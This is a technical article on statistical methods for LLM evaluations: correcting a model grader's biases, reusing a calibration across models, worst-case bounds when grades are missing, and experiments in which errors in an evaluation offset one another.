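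The calibration set can have a different pass rate from the evaluation, so a team can include many failures in it even if failures are rare in the evaluation. But the grader's error rates must be the same in both sets, and in every category that uses the correction. If the grader is more lenient in one language than another and a single pair of error rates is used for both, the correction will be wrong for at least one of them.

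The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes wrong answers as often as right ones. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the numerator. An error of 1 point in the reported pass rate becomes 1.7 points in the corrected score when J is 0.6, and 10 points when J is 0.1. If a grader never runs and the software stores the same default for every answer, J is 0 and no formula can recover the score.

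### Measuring the grader's average error

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random subset of the answers, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average error on that subset from its overall score:

p − avg(grader's verdict − human label)

This is doubly robust estimation with the grader's verdict as the prediction and an equal chance of a human label for every answer.

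In the same example, wrong passes and wrong failures balance across the two categories, so a labelled sample drawn from both has an average error of zero, apart from chance. Prediction-powered inference therefore subtracts nothing, which leaves the overall score at the correct 75% but the category scores at the incorrect 87% and 63%. To correct those, the evaluator has to measure the error in each category separately. Adding 8 points to the first and subtracting 8 from the second gives the true rates of 95% and 55%.

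Rogan–Gladen could use one calibration set for both categories because the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both. The grader's average error differed between the categories because it also depends on the share of answers that are right. For the same reason, the average error differs between a calibration set and an evaluation with different pass rates. Lee and colleagues simulated an evaluation with a true pass rate of 50% and calibration sets with pass rates from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, while Rogan–Gladen was not.

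PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, starts from the average human label and adds λ times the difference between the grader's pass rate on the unlabelled answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give formulas for the precision of these methods. The table applies them to the example, assuming 100 human labels in each category in addition to the 1,000 answers that only the grader has seen:

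| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 95% | Standard error at a true rate of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.4 points | 4.5 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |

In the easier category, a team would do better to ignore the grader than to use either of the two older corrections. Pooling all 200 labels improves Rogan–Gladen to 4.3 and 5.9 points, and is valid here because the error rates are equal, but the correction is still less precise than the human labels alone.

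Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, Rogan–Gladen is never more precise than prediction-powered inference. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be for pass-or-fail grades. They tested the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the preferences as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and similar methods, compared with 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen. For one pair of models, intervals around GPT-5.2's raw verdicts nearly always contained the true win rate because its errors happened to balance at that rate, but for another pair the intervals never contained it.

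These corrections assume that the human labels are a random sample of the answers under evaluation. If reviewers label only the answers that a filter flagged, they measure the grader's error only on those answers. Earlier work also found that prediction-powered inference could do worse than the human labels alone when there were very few of them. For this reason, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for these corrections, sets a minimum of 15 labelled items.

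### Corrections within categories

Measuring the grader's error separately in each category prevents the errors from cancelling, but it takes many more labels. An evaluation with 25 categories would need 2,500 labels at 100 per category.

Kim shows how to divide a limited number of reviews between categories using R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the grader's ratings explain. Suppose there are two categories of 500 answers, with R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the evaluator wants an overall score as precise as 200 human ratings would give. The plan with the fewest reviews has people review 33 answers in the first category and 61 in the second. Because the plan is designed for the overall score, the category estimates are less precise. By the same variance formula, they are only as precise as about 130 and 80 human ratings. A team that will make a decision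 about the second category should review more of it than the plan suggests.

Some methods group by the grader's confidence rather than by the type of task. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates a failure rate and two error rates for each confidence band. It restricts the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels, which introduces some bias but reduces variance, and then takes a weighted average of the failure rates. Mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best competing method. This makes the overall score more accurate, but a single confidence band can contain several languages or kinds of task whose errors can still offset one another.

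Correcting the grader may be unnecessary. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided answers into ten bands by the grader's score, had people label a random sample from each, and averaged the human labels with each band weighted by its size. This weighted average is unbiased however bad the grader is, because the grader only affects which answers people label. Adding the best fixed correction based on the grader's scores reduced mean squared error by only another 1.00–5.27% in their main tests. Labelling fewer answers in bands where the grader was confident sometimes increased the error, because human judgments varied more in those bands than the grader's confidence suggested.

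Separate corrections matter most where the grader's errors differ between categories. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a language model's labels with those of individual human raters. On two datasets, the rate of disagreement did not differ significantly between demographic groups. On a third, the model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black raters and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. A disagreement rate does not show the direction of the errors, so evaluators need to compare the average signed error in each category. In the example above, the grader misgrades 11% of one category and 19% of the other, but the biases are the same size and have opposite signs.

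Evaluators may also not know which categories to compare. A grader's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, people prefer the first of two answers in 70% of the cases where the grader is 70% confident that they will. A grader can be calibrated overall but overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones. *Multicalibration* requires the grader to be approximately calibrated within many groups at once, at each level of confidence.

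*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the confidence of language models that grade by comparing pairs of answers. Its software uses that confidence and a numerical representation of the difference between the two answers to find patterns in the grader's errors on a human-labelled set, then adjusts the confidence to remove them. Across five datasets, the median reduction in calibration error was 64% for groups based on the order of the answers, 60% for length, and 46% for whether an answer came from the grader's own model family. The best reductions from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. The adjusted grader also agreed with people 4.6 percentage points more often on average.

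The software found these patterns without a list of groups, but naming the groups helped further. The largest calibration error related to answer order fell from 3.7% to 2.5% on a dataset of 53,800 comparisons, and from 13.4% to a still large 12.5% on a dataset of only 709. The method cannot remove an error that its representation of the answers does not capture. Its guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, so errors in rare categories, which the overall score already dilutes, are among the hardest to correct.

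### Sharing one calibration between models

Human labels are expensive, so a team that has measured its grader's error rates on one model's answers will want to reuse those rates for the next model. The team can do this with the Rogan–Gladen correction if the error rates are the same for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the rates change.

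Suppose the team corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B. With a large calibration set, the bias in A's corrected pass rate is

[θ × (difference in q1) − (1 − θ) × (difference in q0)] / J

where θ is A's true pass rate, each difference is A's value minus B's, and J is the value for B. If the grader recognizes fewer of A's correct answers than of B's, the corrected score for A is too low. If it also misses more of A's wrong answers, that pushes the score up again, so the two differences can partly cancel. Dividing by J magnifies whatever remains.

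Fiedler first ran simulations in which model B was truly 5 points more accurate than model A. One set varied J for model A while keeping J for model B 0.05 higher. Rogan–Gladen intervals with a shared calibration missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and the problem got worse as J fell. Another set fixed J at 0.3 for model A and widened the gap in J between the models from 0 to 0.3. At the widest gap, Rogan–Gladen with a shared calibration had more bias than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with human labels from both models stayed close to the intended 95% coverage as J varied and remained fairly stable as the gap widened. Rogan–Gladen with separate calibrations avoided much of the bias but was imprecise.

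Fiedler then used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two larger models graded their reasoning without seeing the final answer. The answer key served as ground truth. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used error rates from Qwen's answers only.

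In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, higher than Qwen's 71.8%. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, mainly because the grader passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers and 75% of Gemma's. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction was based on the assumption that the grader would also pass nearly all of Gemma's correct answers. Under that assumption, Gemma's low raw score implied many more wrong answers, so its estimated accuracy fell to 24.4%. Fiedler's formula predicts an error of about −46 points from sharing the calibration, and the actual error was −52. After this correction, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin.

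The table gives the estimated difference in accuracy, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The grader is Mistral Large except in engineering, where it is Gemma 4 31B.

| Subject | True difference | Raw scores | Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | PPI++, labels from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
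| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to +6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +1.2 (−1.9 to +4.3) | +2.9 (−4.6 to +10.8) | +5.5 (−3.9 to +14.8) |

PPI++ gave the correct sign in biology but overestimated Gemma's lead, and its interval narrowly excluded the true difference. Calibrating Rogan–Gladen separately for each model produced an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, which is too wide to be useful. Fiedler advises reporting J for each model and the difference between them before trusting any corrected comparison, and making weaker claims when J is low.

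Those figures were a clear warning in biology but not in maths. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so the grader might have been equally good on both models. Yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the two models were almost tied. Fiedler therefore treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration.

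In law, the raw comparison was almost exactly right even though both scores were about 39 points too high. Mistral Large put Gemma at 72.3% and Qwen at 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%, and subtracting one score from the other removed the error. In a comparison, unlike an average, errors cancel when they have the same sign. They also cancelled in engineering, where Gemma 4 31B put both models about 15 points too low. PPI++ estimated each model's accuracy much better in engineering, to within 4 points, but its estimate of the difference was worse than the raw one. A team that checked only the difference would therefore have rejected the method that scored each model more accurately.

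Fiedler's results are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues, because the two studies address different situations. Chen and colleagues found that PPI++ is the most precise method when people have labelled a random sample of the answers under evaluation. PPI++ loses that advantage when the labels come from another model's answers, because Fiedler shows that it must then use a λ of 1/J to remain unbiased, which makes it the same as Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen still works if the new model has a different pass rate, as Lee and colleagues found, but not if the grader's error rates have changed, and a team needs human labels for the new model's answers to check that. Reusing old labels therefore saves much less than expected. Error rates can also differ between categories, so a team comparing two models across five categories needs labelled answers from all ten combinations, or good evidence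 that the grader's error rates are the same in each.

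## Bounds on a score when part of the log is missing

Each correction in the previous section produces a single estimate and depends on an assumption about the runs that lack good data. Evaluators can instead leave those runs unknown and calculate the lowest and highest scores consistent with the log, called the *worst-case bounds*. These bounds contain the true overall rate and the true rate for every category, even when grades are missing not at random. But they can be too wide to show which category is worse, and the assumptions that narrow them can be wrong.

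### Filling in every possible outcome

The failure rate over all runs is a weighted average of two rates:

true rate = P(R = 1) × (rate among graded runs) + P(R = 0) × (rate among ungraded runs)

The log supplies everything here except the last rate, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The score is lowest if that rate is 0 and highest if it is 1, and the difference between these bounds is P(R = 0), the share of runs without a grade. Manski (2026) derives the bounds this way in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* and dates their formal study to his own work in 1989. Economists call such bounds *sharp*, meaning that the data and assumptions do not justify any narrower range.

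In the worked example, half of the runs in each category have no grade, so every range is 50 points wide:

| Category | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| B | 7.5% | 57.5% | 30% |
| All | 9% | 59% | 18% |

These are the same rates the software produced earlier by storing every ungraded run as a pass or every ungraded run as a failure. Either default alone gives a biased score, but the true rate must lie between the two. A's true rate is at the bottom of its range because reviewers graded all of A's failing runs. An analyst who trimmed the ends of the range as implausible would have excluded the true rate.

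The ranges for A and B overlap almost completely. B's failure rate could be up to 47.5 points higher than A's or up to 52.5 points lower, so the log does not show which category is worse.

Pooling the categories gives an overall range as wide as the weighted average of the category ranges, which is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 50 points. Errors in the estimates for A and B can cancel because they can have opposite signs, but the widths of the ranges can't cancel because they are never negative.

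### Narrower bounds that exclude the truth

Analysts can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the result less believable. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

One simple assumption is that ungraded runs fail at a rate within some number of points, δ, of the rate among graded runs. Setting δ to 0 treats the graded runs as representative, and raising it allows a larger difference. A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation for several values of δ. This is the result for the worked example:

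| Largest allowed difference (δ) | All (true rate 18%) | A (true rate 10%) | B (true rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 18% | 20% | 15% |
| 10 points | 13% to 23% | 15% to 25% | 10% to 20% |
| 20 points | 9% to 28% | 10% to 30% | 7.5% to 25% |
| 30 points | 9% to 33% | 10% to 35% | 7.5% to 30% |
| No limit | 9% to 59% | 10% to 60% | 7.5% to 57.5% |

With a limit of 10 points, the overall range is 13% to 23%, which contains the true rate of 18%, but the ranges for A and B both exclude their true rates. The assumption holds for the whole log, where graded and ungraded runs both fail 18% of the time, but not within either category. In A, 20% of graded runs fail and none of the ungraded runs do. In B, 15% of graded runs and 45% of ungraded runs fail. These differences offset each other, just as the errors in the category rates did. Even a random check of the ungraded runs would appear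 to support the assumption if the team pooled the results from A and B.

With a limit below 5 points, the range for A lies entirely above the range for B. A team that used such a limit would wrongly conclude, with apparent certainty, that A was worse. The team would do better to report how large δ can be before its conclusion fails. Here, the conclusion that A fails more often than B depends on ungraded runs failing at nearly the same rate as graded ones in both categories. Readers who know about the filter in A and the crashing script in B would have good reason to doubt that.

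Another kind of assumption is that several groups have the same true rate, which must then lie within every group's range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients have survival probabilities between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true probability is the same for all three, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The result would be the same without the first clinician's range, even though that range is the narrowest.

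An evaluation team could use the same method if it assigned runs at random to several servers and some servers lost more grades than others. Random assignment makes it reasonable to expect nearly equal failure rates across the servers. Failure rates can differ between kinds of task, so it would be wrong to assume equal rates for A and B.

### Partial results

Missing data sometimes leave less uncertainty about a score than the number of incomplete records suggests. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when to carry out a request, when to ask a question first, and when to propose changing a constraint that makes the request impossible. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached its token limit before finishing 185 of 8,640 responses. Its accuracy is 83.46% if all 185 count as wrong and 85.60% if they all count as right. The 2.14-point difference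 equals the percentage of responses that were unfinished.

The overall range does not show how much the categories differ. The model failed to finish 115 of 2,160 object-allocation tasks, but only 5 of 2,160 meeting-scheduling tasks. The range for accuracy is therefore 5.3 points wide for object allocation and 0.2 points wide for meeting scheduling.

Li and colleagues also arranged the tasks in groups of six and counted a group as correct only if all six decisions were correct. The unfinished responses affected 144 of the 1,440 groups. Three ways of scoring them give:

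| Treatment of the 144 incomplete groups | Correct groups | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as incorrect | 502 of 1,440 | 34.86% |
| Assume that every unfinished response was right | 526 of 1,440 | 36.53% |
| Drop them | 502 of 1,296 | 38.73% |

The observed-only estimate is higher than any score the model could have achieved, because dropping the incomplete groups discards known failures. In 120 of the 144 incomplete groups, the model had already made a wrong decision, so the unfinished responses could not have changed the outcome. Only the other 24 were undecided, which is why the range of possible scores is less than 2 points wide even though 10% of the groups were incomplete.

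The same reasoning applies to runs that a time or step limit cuts short. If an evaluation treats any run with a harmful action as a failure, a run with one before the cut-off has already failed. Analysts need to consider both outcomes only for the other interrupted runs.

### When every answer has a grade

A score can be uncertain even if the graded fraction is 100%. In *self-consistency*, a model answers the same question several times and gives its most frequent answer. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) study logs that record whether each answer was correct but not which wrong answers were the same.

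Suppose a log contains 20 answers to a question, and 8 of them give the one correct answer. An evaluator draws 9 of the 20 at random, takes a vote, and breaks any tie at random. If all 12 wrong answers agree, the correct answer needs at least 5 of the 9 votes, and its chance of winning is 20.5%. If the 12 wrong answers all differ, 2 correct votes are enough to win and a single correct vote produces a nine-way tie, so the chance of winning is 97.8%. A log that records only whether each answer was correct is the same in both cases.

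For k votes, let R be the number of correct answers drawn. Gui and colleagues prove that these are the sharp bounds on the accuracy of the vote:

lowest = P(R > k/2) + ½ × P(R = k/2)

highest = P(R ≥ 2) + (1/k) × P(R = 1)

Accuracy is lowest when all the wrong answers agree, because together they form the strongest possible rival to the correct answer. Splitting them among more answers can only help the correct one, so accuracy is highest when no two wrong answers match.

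Recording the number of answer options lowers the upper bound. In a question with four options, the 12 wrong answers can be spread over only three alternatives. The correct answer is most likely to win when each alternative has 4 of them, and its chance is then 70.3% instead of 97.8%. The number of invalid answers matters too, because an invalid answer uses up a draw without adding a vote. If the log did not show that the 12 wrong answers were valid, they might all have been invalid. In that case, the correct answer would win whenever the evaluator drew it at least once, which happens 99.9% of the time.

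Gui and colleagues measured these effects on 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark covering graduate-level subjects. They used 80 stored answers per question from each of four model configurations and studied votes of 9. With only correct and incorrect labels, the range for a configuration's accuracy was 16–33 points wide, about as large as the differences between the configurations. Adding the number of invalid answers reduced the width to 11–21 points, and adding the number of options reduced it to 8–14. A log that keeps the count of every distinct answer removes this uncertainty.

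An analyst could get a single estimate instead of a range by assuming that wrong answers agree to the same degree on every question. The estimate would be too high for questions where wrong answers agree more than assumed and too low for questions where they agree less. These errors could offset each other in the benchmark average.

### Bounding a difference

Subtracting one range from another often exaggerates the uncertainty about a difference. Gui and colleagues asked whether 17 votes are more accurate than 9. The simple method subtracts the lowest accuracy with 9 votes from the highest with 17 to get the upper bound, and the highest with 9 from the lowest with 17 to get the lower bound. But this can combine an accuracy that requires the wrong answers to agree with one that requires them to differ, which is impossible because both accuracies come from the same stored answers.

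They instead calculated the difference between the two accuracies under each possible pattern of agreement. This narrowed the range for the average difference on SuperGPQA by a median of 77.7%. It also showed whether extra votes helped or hurt for 25.1% of model-question combinations, up from 1.9%. The range for the whole benchmark still included zero for all four configurations. The true gains were only 0.19 to 0.56 points, so even a fairly narrow range included zero.

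The worked example has a similar overlap. Suppose the team wants to know whether A's failure rate is above the overall rate. Subtracting the overall range from A's range gives a difference between −49 and +51 points. But the ungraded runs in A also count towards the overall rate, so assuming that they failed raises both rates. Because A makes up 60% of the runs, A's rate minus the overall rate is always 0.4 times the difference between A's rate and B's. This narrows the range to between −19 and +21 points, and the true difference is −8. The range for a direct comparison of A with B can't be narrowed this way, because the two categories share no runs.

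Shared uncertainty can help even more in comparing two decision rules. Economists and computer scientists use the term *selective labels* when an outcome is known only after a certain decision. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. A team that monitors AI agents has the same problem when it blocks an action and never learns whether the action would have caused harm.

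Suppose the team has two classifiers for predicting harm and 1,000 past actions, 500 of which have known outcomes. On those 500, the old classifier makes 100 mistakes and the new one makes 40. The worst-case bounds on their error rates over all 1,000 actions are 10% to 60% and 4% to 54%, which overlap too much to show which classifier is more accurate. But suppose the two disagree on only 40 of the other 500 actions. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the unknown outcome does not affect the difference between their error rates. The new classifier makes 20 fewer mistakes overall if the old one is right about all 40, and 100 fewer if the old one is wrong about all 40. Its error rate is therefore between 2 and 10 percentage points lower, whatever the missing outcomes were.

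Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a more general result for an algorithm that makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups of people. They fill in every missing outcome so that the existing algorithm's decision is correct, which is the hardest case for any replacement. If a replacement can still reduce errors in both groups without widening the gap between their shares of "yes" decisions, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are. Because errors must fall in each group separately, a gain in one group cannot make up for a loss in the other. The theorem requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, so it does not apply if the decision-maker always rejects one type. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

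### Limits on the grader's mistakes

Bounds can also allow for an unreliable grader. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) first shows that if nothing is known about a model grader's accuracy, its results are consistent with any true rate of good answers from 0 to 100%, because it might give the same mix of verdicts whether answers are good or bad. Adding more model graders does not narrow this range, because they may all make the same mistakes. Assuming only that good answers are at least as likely to pass as bad ones does not narrow it either, since the grader could still be useless.

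A labelled sample can provide minimum values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Call these minimums a and b, and let p be the pass rate that the grader reports. The true pass rate θ then satisfies

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

with the range cut off at 0 and 1. The upper limit holds because the grader passes at least a share a of the good answers, so p is at least aθ. The lower limit follows in the same way from the bad answers. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen estimate, this range needs only minimum values for the two accuracy rates and allows the grader to be better than they indicate.

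The grader in the earlier example reported pass rates of 87% and 63% for two categories whose true rates were 95% and 55%. If the team has established only that sensitivity is at least 0.85 and specificity at least 0.65 in both categories, the first category's true pass rate must be between 80% and 100%, and the second's between 43% and 74%. These ranges do not overlap, so the first category is certainly better. The ranges are too wide to determine whether the first category's true rate is at least 90% or whether the second's is below 60%, and the reported rates are on the wrong side of both thresholds.

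Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied the method to 1,000 responses that experts had labelled as toxic or not. The experts judged 65.0% of them toxic, while GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Using cautious minimums of 75.5% for GPT-4's sensitivity and 82.3% for its specificity, they estimated that between 46.8% and 74.4% of the responses were toxic. They allowed for chance in the labelled sample when setting the minimums, but note that estimating the minimums from separate data would make the test stricter.

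They also compared two ways of storing verdicts from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. Based on the measured accuracy rates, with no allowance for chance, the range was 49.7% to 70.7% when the log recorded which model gave each verdict. It was nearly twice as wide, 34.8% to 73.1%, when the log recorded only how many models flagged each response. GPT-4 was far more accurate than Claude-2, but an analyst who has only the count cannot give GPT-4's verdicts more weight.

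### Using a model's assessment of the ungraded runs

A run without a grade may still have a full transcript that a language model can assess. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, use such assessments as *weak shadow variables*. A shadow variable is a measurement that exists for every run and is related to the outcome. The model's assessment does not have to be accurate, but the main assumption is that, among runs with the same true outcome and recorded features, it is unrelated to whether the run has a grade.

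The method can recover both category rates in the worked example. Suppose a model flags 80% of failing runs and 20% of passing runs. The team can learn these percentages from the graded runs because it calculates them separately for each outcome, so it doesn't matter that failing runs are over-represented in A and under-represented in B. In B, the model would flag 94 of the 200 ungraded runs, or 47%. If x is the share of those runs that failed, then 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.47, so x is 45%, or 90 runs. Adding the 30 known failures gives 120 of 400, or 30%, which is the true rate. In A, the model would flag 20% of the ungraded runs, the same as its rate for passing runs, so none of them failed and the category's rate is 10%.

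These answers are exact because there are only two outcomes and the model distinguishes between them. With more outcomes, such as ratings from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no assessment usually leaves a range of possible answers.

The assumption would fail in B if malformed output both crashed the grading script and made the model more likely to flag a run. If the model flagged 90% of the failing runs that crashed the script, rather than 80%, the estimate for B would rise from 30% to about 34%. The model also should not be the filter that selected runs for review, because a passing run it flagged by mistake would then be more likely to have a grade than other passing runs.

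The graded data cannot confirm the assumption, so Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong provide a sensitivity analysis. It allows the odds of a missing grade, among runs with the same outcome, to vary with the model's assessment by up to a chosen factor. In the example, a factor of 1.2 gives B a range of 27% to 33%, and a factor of 1.5 gives about 22% to 37%. Both are much narrower than the worst-case range of 7.5% to 57.5%.

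Their main test used 3,300 customer-service conversations from the retailer JD.com, each rated from 1 to 5 by human annotators. Language models playing customers then determined which ratings would be missing, and other language-model prompts supplied the assessments. The average width of the range for the mean rating fell by about 89%, from 2.05 to 0.23 points.

The best prompts asked a neutral auditor a factual question, such as whether the conversation had resolved the customer's problem. Prompts that asked the model to imitate a particular customer could predict ratings better, but they were more likely to pick up traits that affected whether the customer left a rating. The main assumption held fairly well in this test. But the missing ratings came from simulated customers, so the result is weaker evidence about how real grades go missing.

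### Bounds and confidence intervals

Worst-case bounds account for unobserved outcomes, whereas confidence intervals account only for chance. Adding more runs does not change the width of the worst-case bounds if the same share of grades is missing each time. Li and colleagues state that their bounds on the unfinished responses do not include sampling uncertainty.

Conclusions about future runs of the same kind must allow for both missing data and sampling error. In the worked example, the ends of the overall range, 9% and 59%, are estimates from 1,000 runs. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 7.2% to 62.0%. With 100 times as many runs, the extended range would be 8.8% to 59.3%. The ordinary 95% interval around the observed-only estimate, 14.6% to 21.4%, is much narrower because it treats the graded runs as a random sample.

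The calculation is harder when the ends of the range come from an optimization, as they do with weak shadow variables. A small change in the data can change which combination of missing outcomes gives the extreme value. The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can then fail. In one simulation by Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, an upper confidence limit from the bootstrap held only 82% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Repeating the calculation on much smaller subsamples brought the rate close to 90%.

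### Whether wide bounds are useful

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 had concluded that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects how little the data show, and that a precise estimate based on a doubtful assumption only hides the problem.

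Cochran's complaint is fair if the aim is to estimate a rate, because a range of 9% to 59% is a poor estimate of how often a system fails. But many decisions do not need an estimate. If a company will release a system only when it fails in at most 5% of runs, the bounds in the worked example are enough to reject it, because the failure rate is at least 10% in A and at least 7.5% in B, whatever happened in the ungraded runs.

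Narrower bounds can also settle a ranking. Li and colleagues gave four models the same 4,320 tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B left 92 of its responses unfinished. However those 92 are scored, its accuracy was between 83.5% and 85.7%, below the 87.3% of the next model, Claude-5-Sonnet. On a stricter measure that also checked the content of each response, it scored between 32.5% and 34.7%, above Claude-5-Sonnet's 31.1%.

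The bounds in the worked example are too wide to show whether A or B needs repair more urgently, so a team that wants to know would have to grade some of the missing runs. Because B's true failure rate is 20 points higher than A's, worst-case bounds are certain to show that B is worse if the missing shares of the two categories add up to less than 20 points, as they do when fewer than 10% of the runs in each category are ungraded. In the worked example, the missing shares add up to 100 points.

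## Experiments with errors introduced or known in advance

Worst-case bounds show how wrong a score could be, but measuring its actual error requires knowing the right answers. In some experiments, researchers use tasks with known answers or introduce the errors themselves. They can then measure the error in each part of an evaluation and see whether errors in other parts offset it.

### Estimates that are too high and too low

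A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 language models 529 of these problems, all with known answers. Each model answered each problem about 350 times. The true answers range from 10^−29 to 10^90, so the study measures errors in orders of magnitude. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one ten times too low has an error of −1.

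For Qwen2.5-7B, the median signed error was +0.03, which corresponds to an estimate 7% too high. The median absolute error, which ignores direction, was 1.92. Half of the model's answers were therefore wrong by a factor of 83 or more, but overestimates and underestimates were about equally common.

The errors vary partly with the size of the true answer. All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's fit for Qwen2.5-7B, a typical estimate is too high by a factor of about 8 when the true answer is 1,000, and too low by a factor of about 18 when it is a billion. Unreliable graders shrink the difference between high and low pass rates in much the same way. For the median model, however, the trend with answer size explains only 17% of the variation in average error from problem to problem. Most of the offsetting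 errors have other causes, which the study does not identify.

The signed error is a poor guide to which model is more accurate:

| Model | Median signed error | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.03 | 1.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +0.07 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.30 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.46 | 2.88 |

Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest signed error of the four, but two of the others are more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B's errors are more one-sided, so fewer of them cancel.

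How much the errors cancel also depends on the mix of problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the models on 15 problems that ask how many objects are in a container, with true answers between 13 and 382, all within the range that the models overestimate. Qwen2.5-7B's mean signed error was +1.09 and its mean absolute error was 1.10, so almost none of the error cancelled. On 500 problems from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, its mean signed error was −0.49. The container set is too small to support firm conclusions on its own, but the results fit the earlier calculation in which a new mix of tasks upset the balance between two categories.

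Medians can make the cancellation look more complete than it is, because a few very large errors affect a mean much more than a median. On the original 529 problems, the mean signed error was positive for all 15 models and reliably different from zero for 10 of them. Because the models all erred in the same direction on average, combining them did not reduce the bias.

Averaging 30 answers from one model to the same question also helped little, reducing the error by a median of only 1.7%. A model's answers to any one problem tend to be wrong in the same direction, so errors cancelled only between different problems. If each answer had been equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have reduced the error by 74–79%.

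Fortuna and Bertalanič also used problems with known answers to fit a correction, which they applied to the remaining problems. The correction removed the overall bias but barely changed the variance of the errors across problems. A team that checked only the average signed error would have thought the correction had eliminated the errors.

The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters, and the researchers had turned off their extended reasoning modes, so stronger models may behave differently. Removing 29 suspicious problems reduced the median absolute error across all models only from 1.86 to 1.78, so mistakes in the answer key are not the main explanation. The study shows errors offsetting each other on a large scale, but these errors are in the models' answers rather than in the grading, so it does not show that missing grades would cause the same effect.

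### Graders with opposite biases

Some evaluators report the average score from a panel of model graders. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) compared scores from 16 model graders with reference scores for 1,000 answers. The scores ran from 1 to 5 and covered helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well each answer followed instructions. Three Claude 4.5 models gave scores that were too low on all four qualities, by 0.5 to 0.8 points on truthfulness. Magistral Small, Gemma 4B and Nemotron 9B gave scores that were too high by similar amounts.

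In a panel with one grader from each group, one might score 0.6 points too low and the other 0.6 too high, and their biases would cancel. Acharya and colleagues did not test such a panel, so this cancellation is only implied. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so a grader that seems too harsh may only be harsher than GPT-4.

Even in a balanced panel, the graders' errors offset each other only on answers that both graders score. If the harsh grader refuses to score harmful answers and the software drops the missing scores, the panel's average is 0.6 points too high for those answers and correct for the rest. If the software instead stores each refusal as a zero, the harmful answers will probably score too low.

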